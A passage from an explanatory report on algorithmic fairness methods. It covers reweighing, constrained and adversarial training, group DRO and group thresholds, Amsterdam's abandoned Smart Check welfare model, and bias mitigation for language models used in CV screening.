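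The numerator is the share of the data such people would make up if group and outcome were unrelated. Half of the lender's 2,000 past applicants are in A and 40% of all applicants repaid, so good payers in A would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the data. They actually make up 25%, so their weight is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
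| A, defaulted | 500 | 1.20 | 600 |
| B, repaid | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| B, defaulted | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each group repays, so group membership no longer predicts repayment. The district no longer predicts it either, because it did so only through which group lived where. When the lender deleted group membership but kept the district, the model still scored the north at 34% and the south at 46%. With these weights, it scores both at 40%.

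Reweighing does much less about variables that predict repayment in their own right. Suppose that 70% of high earners and 20% of low earners repay, in both groups, and that high earners make up 60% of A but only 20% of B. This gives the familiar base rates of 50% for A and 30% for B. A model that uses only income scores high earners at 70% and low earners at 20%. Reweighing changes these scores to 66% and 23%. Either way, a lender with a threshold of 50% approves all the high earners and none of the low earners, so it still approves 60% of A and 20% of B.

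If the model is also given group membership, reweighing has a larger and odder effect. High earners now score 61% in A and 78% in B, although in the records they repaid at the same rate in both groups.

Kamiran and Calders tested other ways to get the same balance. In relabelling, the lender would record 100 of A's borderline good payers as defaulters and 100 of B's borderline defaulters as good payers. In resampling, it would duplicate some records and drop others until the counts matched the last column of the table. Relabelling and a form of resampling that concentrates on borderline cases reduced the gap in selection rates with the least loss of accuracy.

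All these methods assume that the gap in the records should not be there. That is reasonable in Kamiran and Calders' example of an employment bureau whose records show employers systematically favouring white men for top jobs. But the reweighing formula gives the same weights even if B's 30% is the true rate, and in that case the model learns something false about B.

### Training under a constraint

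A developer can instead leave the data alone and change what the training aims for. Ordinary training looks for the model h with the fewest errors. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, add a condition:

minimise err(h), subject to |selection rate in group g − overall selection rate| ≤ ε for every group g.

The developer chooses ε, the largest difference allowed. For equalized odds, the same condition applies separately to people who repaid and people who defaulted. Calibration and equal precision don't fit this form because they concern people with a given score or decision, and that set of people changes whenever the model changes.

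To solve the problem, Agarwal and colleagues put a price, λ, on breaking each condition and combine everything in one quantity:

L = err(h) + sum over conditions of λ × (violation − ε).

They treat this as a game. A learner chooses the model so as to make L small, and an opponent sets the penalties so as to make L large. For the lender it would run roughly as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model and measure the selection rate in each group.
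2. If the rate is too high in A, raise the cost of approving people in A and lower the cost of approving people in B.
3. Retrain the model with the new costs.
4. Repeat until neither side could gain much by changing its choice.

A little algebra shows what the penalties do. Let a wrong decision cost 1, and let the penalty add δ to the cost of approving anyone in A and subtract δ for anyone in B. For an applicant in A with repayment probability s, approval has an expected cost of (1 − s) + δ and refusal has an expected cost of s. Approval is cheaper when

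s > (1 + δ)/2.

With δ at 0.1, the learner approves people in A above 0.55 and people in B above 0.45. So if group membership is one of the model's inputs, constrained training amounts to setting separate thresholds. Otherwise, the learner has to approximate those thresholds as closely as possible using income, district and the other inputs, and some people in A will gain or lose because they resemble typical members of B.

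The final model is a mixture of all the models from the successive rounds, with one drawn at random for each decision. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers, which a lender might struggle to explain. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of penalties and keeps a single model, but it becomes impractical with more than a few groups. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker for small groups. At best, the leftover gap shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it may be ten times as large for a group with 100 training examples as for one with 10,000.

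### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. The predictor estimates an outcome, such as repayment, and the adversary learns to guess the person's group from the predictor's score. If the adversary can guess no better with the score than without it, the score carries no information about group membership, which is statistical parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the score improves its guesses only by adding information about the group beyond what the outcome provides.

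Call the predictor's error L_P and the adversary's error L_A. The two objectives are

adversary: minimise L_A

predictor: minimise L_P − α × L_A,

where α sets how hard the predictor works against the adversary. In practice, each training step changes the predictor's weights by an amount proportional to

−(∇L_P − proj ∇L_P − α∇L_A).

Here ∇L_P and ∇L_A are the gradients, the directions in which each error rises fastest. Moving against ∇L_P improves the predictions. The projection term (proj) removes the part of that move along ∇L_A, because that part could lower the adversary's error. The α term raises the adversary's error.

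Zhang and colleagues tried this on American census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They aimed for equalized odds between men and women.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners the model missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Others it labelled high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The method closed both gaps almost completely, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the model missed 222 more high-earning men than before and only two fewer high-earning women. This is called levelling down, because the gap in missed high earners closed by making results worse for men, with almost no improvement for women. If a lender approved everyone the model labelled a high earner, nearly all the additional women approved would be among the 193 more women wrongly given that label.

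In a simulation in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on a sensitive attribute and a proxy correlated with it. Ordinary training put a weight of 0.7 on each. Adversarial training put 0.6 on the proxy and −0.6 on the attribute, so the model used the attribute to cancel out the proxy. A model without access to the attribute could not have cancelled the proxy this way.

The method is also difficult to train. In early runs it produced models closer to statistical parity than to the equalized odds Zhang and colleagues wanted, and they had to increase α gradually during training to fix this. They warn that poor settings can make training fail altogether.

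### Training for the group with the most errors

The methods so far try to make groups' results equal. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, tries to make the model as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Ordinary training and group DRO minimise different things:

ordinary: the average loss over everyone

group DRO: the largest of the groups' average losses.

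The method is meant for groups with few training examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on three tasks with rare groups. In one, a network classified celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Each pair of figures in the table gives overall accuracy, then accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

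| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO, usual settings | Group DRO, training stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO greatly improved results on only one of the three tasks. Large networks can memorise their training data, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing to correct and the errors appear only on new examples. Stopping training early, or otherwise preventing an exact fit, solved this. Early stopping alone did not help. When Sagawa and colleagues used it with ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group in the hair-colour task fell to 25.0%.

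These gains are large and the drawback is modest, but they come from recognising birds, hair and sentences, where there is a right answer that better training can find. Lending involves more uncertainty that training can't remove. The group with the most errors also may not be the disadvantaged one. The lender's model makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants in A and 120 in B, because A's base rate of 50% makes its members harder to predict. If loss tracks mistakes, group DRO would concentrate on A. It helps to split people by outcome as well as by attribute, as Sagawa and colleagues do. The lender would then have four groups, with error rates of 20% for good payers in both A and B and for defaulters in A, and 8.6% for defaulters in B. Making all four rates equal would achieve equalized odds, but the model could do that just by making more mistakes about B's defaulters.

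### Separate thresholds

The lender can also keep the model and set a different threshold for each group. Suppose it wants statistical parity, with 40% of each group approved, which keeps the total at 800 loans. It raises the threshold in A until 100 fewer people qualify and lowers it in B until 100 more do. The 100 it drops in A were its weakest approvals there, and 60% of them would have repaid. The 100 it adds in B are the strongest applicants it used to refuse there, and 40% of them repay.

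| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 340 | 240 | 280 |
| Approved, would default | 100 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 12% | 8.6% | 17% |
| Precision | 80% | 85% | 80% | 70% |

The selection rate gap is now zero, but the equal opportunity gap has risen from zero to 25 points in B's favour. Accuracy falls from 84% to 82%, which means 40 fewer correct decisions out of 2,000. In A, the lender makes 60 fewer correct approvals and 40 more correct refusals. In B, it makes 40 more correct approvals and 60 fewer correct refusals. If a repaid loan earns £100 and a default loses £100, profit falls from £48,000 to £44,000.

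Sixty people in A who would have repaid no longer get loans, and 40 people in B who would have repaid now do. Another 60 people in B get loans they will not repay, and it is debatable whether these loans help them.

Closing only half the gap would lose far fewer than half as many correct decisions, because the first decisions to change are for the people nearest the cut-off. If the chance of repayment changes steadily on either side of the old 50% cut-off, changing the decisions for 50 people in each group loses about 10 correct decisions instead of 40.

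A separate cut-off for each group is enough to achieve equal opportunity, but equalized odds usually also requires some random decisions. In the lender's original decisions, only the false positive rates differ between the groups. To match them without changing its decisions in A, the lender could pick 16% of B's applicants at random, ignore their scores, and approve four-fifths of them by lottery. This raises the false positive rate in B to 20% and leaves the true positive rate at 80%. The lender would probably find this hard to defend to a customer.

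Hardt and colleagues' own method uses chance less blatantly. It sets two cut-offs for each group and gives people between them a set probability of approval. They tested several rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for an imaginary lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. They compared each rule with the most profitable policy, which sets a separate threshold for each race with no regard for fairness.

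| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds is expensive for the lender because its predictions for every group can be no more accurate than those for the group it predicts worst. It also makes loans slightly harder to get for people of every race who would repay them. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the lender bearing the cost, because it can reduce that cost by improving its predictions for the groups it understands least. With a single threshold, the lender's poor predictions harm those groups instead.

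The same paper also proves that a lender can't always tell from scores, groups and outcomes what any such correction is doing. In one imagined case, the most accurate score relies on something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals race but has no bearing on repayment. In another, it relies on wealth, which determines repayment and differs by race. The scores, groups and outcomes can follow exactly the same pattern in both cases, even though an adjustment that stops racial profiling in the first compensates for unequal wealth in the second.

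### What each method needs to know

All these methods require knowing people's group membership at some stage, but only separate thresholds always require it for each new applicant.

| Method | Group membership in training | Group membership at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Better labels and samples | Not needed to train, but needed to check the result | No |
| Reweighing, relabelling, resampling | Yes | No |
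| Constrained training | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Optional |
| Group DRO | Yes | No |
| Separate thresholds | Not needed to train, but needed to set the thresholds | Yes |

An organisation that has never recorded its applicants' race therefore cannot use any of the algorithms to reduce a racial gap. Agarwal and colleagues called training without that information an open problem. A deployer that has bought a finished model and cannot retrain it can still adjust thresholds, using only totals by group, score and outcome. This may be unlawful, however, because it would treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

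### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighing on a real system, measured the results before and during live use, and let journalists examine them. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, draws on city documents and interviews. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection. According to Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025),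 the city's main aim was to keep people from receiving too much and having to repay it.

After the childcare benefits scandal, the city chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. Its 15 inputs included assets and earlier benefit claims but not gender, age, nationality or postcode. The city consulted academics, the firm Deloitte and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates.

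The training data, drawn from 3,400 past investigations, were weaker. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with them. The city admitted that the label, "investigation-worthy", depended on staff members' judgment. More than half of the training cases also had that label, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

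As its measure of fairness, the city chose the number of people the model wrongly flagged in a group, divided by everyone in that group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
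| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The gap is 4 points on the city's measure and 18 points on the false positive rate, and the Dutch fare worse on the last measure. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the measures were bound to conflict. The figures can't show how much of the difference in base rates came from the applicants and how much from the staff who had judged them.

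In May 2022, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators reviewed the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

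The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Investigation-worthy cases counted for less if the applicant was non-Western and for more if the applicant was Western, and cases with nothing to investigate were weighted the opposite way. Kamiran and Calders' formula adjusts weights in these directions when a group has a high recorded rate of investigation-worthy cases. In tests, the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the city had not checked, already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that difference also grew.

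In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city publicized its findings. The *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register states that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive attributes, and that it selects applications better than staff do. That text was still there in September 2025, two years after the tool went out of use.

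The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023 (the city and the journalists give different months), and this time investigations had real consequences. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

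The model had learned from data in which most cases were worth investigating, so its cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced the excess investigations. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Chance may account for some of it. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. The weights may also have corrected for a pattern that was weaker among the new applicants. The measure may be partly at fault too, since a flag counted as wrong only when investigators found nothing. If investigators were less likely to find fault with women and Dutch people, those groups would appear to be wrongly flagged more often, whether a model or a person flagged them.

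Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for officials to run on the real data and received only the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but he conceded that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

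### Repair it or drop it

Some critics had wanted the city to stop long before the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thought no adjustment could fix some of Smart Check's problems. Reweighting by nationality might equalise results for migrants as a whole but still leave migrant women worse off. Correcting that might still leave migrant women in certain neighbourhoods worse off, and the problem could recur in smaller and smaller groups until they were too small for anyone to check. He also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do next.

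In March 2022, the council of benefit recipients urged the city to abandon the experiment because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, a tool that catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag about 38 fraudulent applications and 155 honest ones out of 1,600. (Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud, so its ratio would have been better.) Safeguards may not overcome such opposition. In a study of benefit recipients summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, the prospect of a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

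Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that dropping the tool sent the city back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased, and that de Zwart's worry about ever smaller groups applies to them too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council of benefit recipients, accepts that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so.

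Running this model wasn't justified, even though Berkers and Chen are right that stopping it also harmed people. The model sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had and was no better at choosing them, so the city would have taken on a new bias for no benefit. The decision would have been much harder if the model had clearly outperformed the caseworkers.

The objection applies more strongly to a tool's purpose than to its statistics. Reweighing, constraints and thresholds all leave that purpose unchanged. Amsterdam's model could have wrongly flagged twice as many people in every group and still met the city's fairness measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for an organisation to answer and document about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the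 data suit it. If Amsterdam had asked about the data at the start, the subjective labels and unrepresentative sample would have given it reasons to pause before training a model.

De Zwart suggested using the same skills to build an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would also make mistakes, probably more often for some groups than others, but someone wrongly flagged might receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

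## Reducing bias in language models

Amsterdam could reweight Smart Check because it controlled the model, the training records and the decision the model supported. An employer that screens CVs with a commercial language model controls only the decision. It uses the model over the internet and usually can't retrain it.

The methods for conventional models also need data that language models lack. Reweighing requires a group and an outcome for every training record, but a language model learns mostly from general text, which has neither. Adjusting the decision threshold requires a score, so an employer whose model answers only yes or no would have to ask it for a score instead.

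The developer can retrain a general-purpose model but doesn't know what customers will use it for. One customer might use it to shortlist engineers, and another to summarise patients' symptoms. A person's sex can matter to a diagnosis but should not affect whether they are shortlisted for an engineering job. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that researchers broadly agree fairness depends on context. Because a general-purpose model is used in many contexts, they set out procedures for providers and deployers to follow rather than prescribing fair outcomes.

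How an organisation can reduce bias in a language model depends on its access to the model. Anyone can change the instructions or documents given to the model, but changing its internal workings requires a copy, which only developers of open-weight models provide.

### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest way to reduce bias is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to ignore race, sex and similar characteristics. On older models this could also make answers much less accurate. In *Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five published anti-bias prompts on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. On average, the prompts cut Llama-3-8B's bias score by 65%, but they also cut its accuracy by 37% on questions where the text gives the answer. For GPT-3.5, the reductions were 58% and 26%.

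One prompt reduced Llama's bias by 86%, but the model then correctly answered only 4% of the questions that the text settled. Random guessing would do much better, so the model was probably choosing the neutral answer despite the evidence in the text. The mildest prompt cut bias by 33% and accuracy by 3%. The prompt's wording clearly matters, and a low bias score may only mean that the model is defaulting to the neutral answer.

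Early tests on hiring were more encouraging because simple anti-bias prompts nearly eliminated the gaps by race and gender, at least when the model saw little more than a CV. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held under more realistic conditions. They varied the names on 111 real IT CVs and asked models whether to interview each candidate. They tried four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and averaged the results.

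Karvonen and Marks found that with a bare prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates, even though the prompt still included the anti-bias instructions. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap across the main tests was 12 points.

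The effect of any one change was hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's language about diversity did not seem to explain the gaps, which were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted it.

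An employer who tested the bare prompt would have found almost no bias, but would then have introduced a large gap by adding its own name and hiring standards. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently reduced gender bias compared with the plain prompt.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, June 2026), a Japanese study, tested an instruction on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers converted 60 American CVs into the *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format, and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names in turn, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored each version out of 10 for two jobs. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average.

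The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women still scored 0.14 points higher, and the instruction's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The margin of error includes a reduction of up to 0.07 points, so the instruction may have helped a little. The researchers tested only one wording, and another might work better, though a company description could undo its effect, as it did for the prompts that Karvonen and Marks tested.

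### Taking the name out

Hoffstedde and colleagues also ran the CVs through a filter that replaced each name with a placeholder. This removed nearly all of the advantage for women, 0.135 points out of 0.139 in the analysis that included the filtered CVs. This was expected, because the male and female versions differed only in the name and were identical without it. The result shows that the filter caught every name, but not that redaction would remove the gap from real CVs, which reveal gender in other ways.

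Removing the names did not raise or lower scores overall, but GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted CVs. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to a clash between the placeholder and the model's safety filter. An employer that didn't count refusals could lose two-fifths of its applicants. The redacted pairs also showed how much scores vary at random, because the two CVs in each pair were identical. Their scores differed about 17% of the time, even with the models' randomness set to zero.

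Real CVs contain many other clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless CVs for real job adverts in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The 18 models they tested could identify ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly. The models inferred ethnicity from languages. When Tan and colleagues removed them, one model's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. The models inferred gender from a combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies, none of which was conclusive alone.

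The same details affected the models' choices. CVs with Chinese or white male markers generally did best, and those with Indian or Malay markers did worst. In head-to-head comparisons with an unmarked CV, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by about 6.5 points on average. Asking the models for a brief explanation before they chose raised the average gap to 7.2 points, though some models improved and others got worse.

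Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as a robotics club for men and baking for women, so the gaps are probably larger than ordinary CVs would produce. Some of the details might also be relevant to the job. A recruiter could reasonably give some weight to a robotics club, for example, because it suggests technical interest. But in a separate test on four models, the CVs differed only in the languages stated, no job required a particular language, and the Chinese version still won most often.

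An employer could remove hobbies from CVs without losing much, but education is harder to leave out. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymised CVs, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Hiding the university would stop this, but it would also hide a qualification.

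Xu and colleagues tried to restore the information that redaction removes. In their method, one copy of the model masks the words that identify social groups, a second puts the groups back with two positive adjectives each, and a third answers the question. On BBQ, versions of this method cut the bias score by up to 88% and accuracy by no more than 7%, a much better trade-off than the anti-bias prompts achieved. The method seems unlikely to work for CVs, though, because describing a candidate as "knowledgeable" to offset a stereotype would give the model evidence that the candidate never supplied.

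### Giving less weight to biased reasoning

Language models can reason in writing before they answer, and the reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. A common way to improve accuracy is to run the model many times on the same question and take a majority vote of its answers. But if most attempts rely on the same stereotype, the winning answer will reflect it.

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a second, small model to score each step of the reasoning for fairness, so that biased attempts would count for less. The procedure was as follows:

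1. Have several Llama models reason through about 4,400 BBQ questions, producing 255,000 separate steps.
2. Have another model, GPT-4o-mini, label each step as biased or unbiased. It labelled 53,500 as biased.
3. Train the small model, called a Fairness Reward Model, to predict these labels.
4. For each new decision, run the main model 32 times and average the fairness scores of the steps in each attempt.
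5. Take a vote in which fairer attempts have more weight.

If attempt k has an average fairness score of r_k, its weight is

w_k = exp(r_k / τ) / (sum over all attempts j of exp(r_j / τ)).

The setting τ controls how much fairness affects the vote. A high value gives an ordinary majority vote, while at a value near zero the fairest attempt almost alone determines the result. Hall and colleagues mostly used 0.2.

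In one example, a model assesses a 21-year-old Black defendant with no earlier charges. In one attempt, the model treats race as irrelevant and rates him low-risk, which gets a fairness score of 0.93. In another, it cites his race as a risk factor and rates him high-risk, which gets 0.70. With τ at 0.2, the fairer attempt has about 3.2 times the weight of the other. If 24 of the 32 attempts were like the biased one and 8 were like the fairer one, the 8 would still narrowly outweigh the 24.

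The method worked on data quite unlike its training questions. On the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by between 25% and 75%, with no significant loss of accuracy. Gender gaps in guessing people's occupations from short biographies narrowed by more than 20%. An instruction to avoid biased reasoning sometimes narrowed the gaps too, but substantially reduced accuracy. Some results were still unfair after the improvements. On the task of identifying abusive online comments, the gap between comments mentioning Christians and those mentioning Muslims began above 60 points, and most of it remained.

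The scorer tends to penalise any mention of a group, however the model uses it. In another case, an attempt that cited a stereotype about Black defendants but decided on other grounds scored 0.744, while one that relied on the stereotype scored 0.745. The fault probably comes from GPT-4o-mini's labels, which matched people's judgments 75% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

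A more serious limitation is that the method can only find bias that the model writes down. The small Llama model in the main experiments stated its bias openly. Karvonen and Marks looked for similar statements from Claude 4 Sonnet, in a test where it chose Black candidates and women for interview 10 to 11 points more often. They read its reasoning on 63 CVs for which changing the race or gender had changed the decision, and found no mention of either, so a Fairness Reward Model would have had nothing to penalise.

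Hall and colleagues also did not compare their method with deleting the defendant's race from the prompt, which takes one run instead of 32. For now, the method looks most useful when the text has to mention the group, as in a comment about a religion.

### Editing the model's internal activity

If the prompt can't stop a model from using race and its reasoning doesn't reveal that it did, another option is to intervene inside the model. A language model processes text through dozens of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in which these numbers can shift. Shifting them in a particular direction makes the model treat a text as more honest, for example, or more hostile.

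Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions that correspond to race and gender and neutralised them. Their method, affine concept editing, works as follows at each layer:

1. Give the model short invented cases, some about white people and some about Black people, and record its activations.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole list to a length of 1. This is the race direction, u.
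3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint between them b.
4. When the model reads a real CV, shift every activation to that midpoint.

For an activation v, the last step is

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u,

where v·u is the distance of v along the race direction. Suppose the average is 3 for white people and 1 for Black people, so b is 2. An activation at 2.7 moves down to 2, one at 0.8 moves up to 2, and nothing changes in any direction at right angles to u. The later layers can then no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and subtracted both corrections, at every layer and for every word.

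In early trials, Karvonen and Marks set the distance to zero instead of moving activations to the midpoint, and the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. These models have unusually large activations, so zero may have been far from the values their later layers normally receive.

After the edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. This held with the company descriptions, with the instruction to accept only the top 10%, and with the university affiliations, even though the directions came from invented cases that indicated race much more directly. No instruction has proved as robust across such different prompts.

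The side effects were mostly small. Where a model had shown no bias before editing, the share of candidates it accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 lost 0.5, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. But MMLU does not measure how well a model chooses employees, and Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the edited models still picked the best candidates. They also left out detailed job descriptions and considered only two races and two genders.

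The edit requires access to the model's activations, so an employer could use it on an open-weight model it runs itself, but not on the commercial models that showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The developers of those models could apply it, including Anthropic, where Marks works.

Later studies have looked for bias inside models whose outputs appear fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had open-weight models decide on mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They found no racial gap in the decisions, but the difference in the models' internal activity between Black and white names grew from layer to layer. By amplifying this difference and adding it back into the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all the decisions for some groups. They conclude that auditors should examine a model's internal activity as well as its outputs.

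These interventions were at least five times as strong as the difference a name normally makes, so they don't show that ordinary applicants face hidden discrimination. There is also evidence that an internal association can have no visible effect on outcomes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction for expertise that influences hiring decisions when researchers push a model along it, yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Tripathy and Buckmann's results raise a practical concern because they show that suppressed bias can return. They brought it back by rewording the prompt, without asking for biased decisions, and by retraining a tiny part of the model. A lender that adapts a fair model to its own documents could bring bias back by accident.

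*Fairness Pruning* (2026) proposes a more local version of internal editing that looks for individual neurons that react differently when only the demographic detail in a prompt changes. Like affine editing, it needs no retraining.

### Retraining on balanced examples

An organisation with its own copy of a model can also train it further. *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on three small open-weight models. The models predicted people's employment, income or credit risk from public datasets, and the researchers measured gaps between men and women.

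Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of every training record with the gender reversed and everything else, including the outcome, unchanged. For a 27-year-old woman who works 46 hours a week and earns a high salary, it adds a man with the same age, hours and salary. As with reweighing, gender then no longer predicts the outcome in the training data, but any gap that comes from working hours or occupation remains.

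Concept unlearning changes the language model before it learns the financial task. The researchers asked it questions such as "Who are wealthy?", each with a stereotyped answer (men) and an opposite one (women). Training made the stereotyped answer less likely and the opposite one more likely, while keeping the model's answers to unrelated questions close to what they had been. It also included a penalty for any remaining difference:

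gap penalty = average of (P(stereotyped answer) − P(opposite answer))².

Without this penalty, training could overshoot and give the model the reverse stereotype. After training with the penalty, Llama-3.1's split on questions about poverty went from 78% stereotyped and 22% opposite to 53% stereotyped and 47% opposite.

The effect on predictions was much smaller. The table gives the selection rate gap between men and women, in percentage points, followed by accuracy. In this version, Llama-3.1 turned each record into numbers and a simple statistical model made the prediction.

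| | Employment | Income | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 8.4 / 74.7% | 30.2 / 81.7% | 7.9 / 80.3% |
| Augmentation | 8.0 / 76.3% | 29.1 / 81.5% | 1.2 / 70.5% |
| Unlearning | 7.1 / 75.1% | 29.9 / 82.0% | 7.3 / 80.5% |
| Both | 1.4 / 76.6% | 28.8 / 81.6% | 1.7 / 70.0% |

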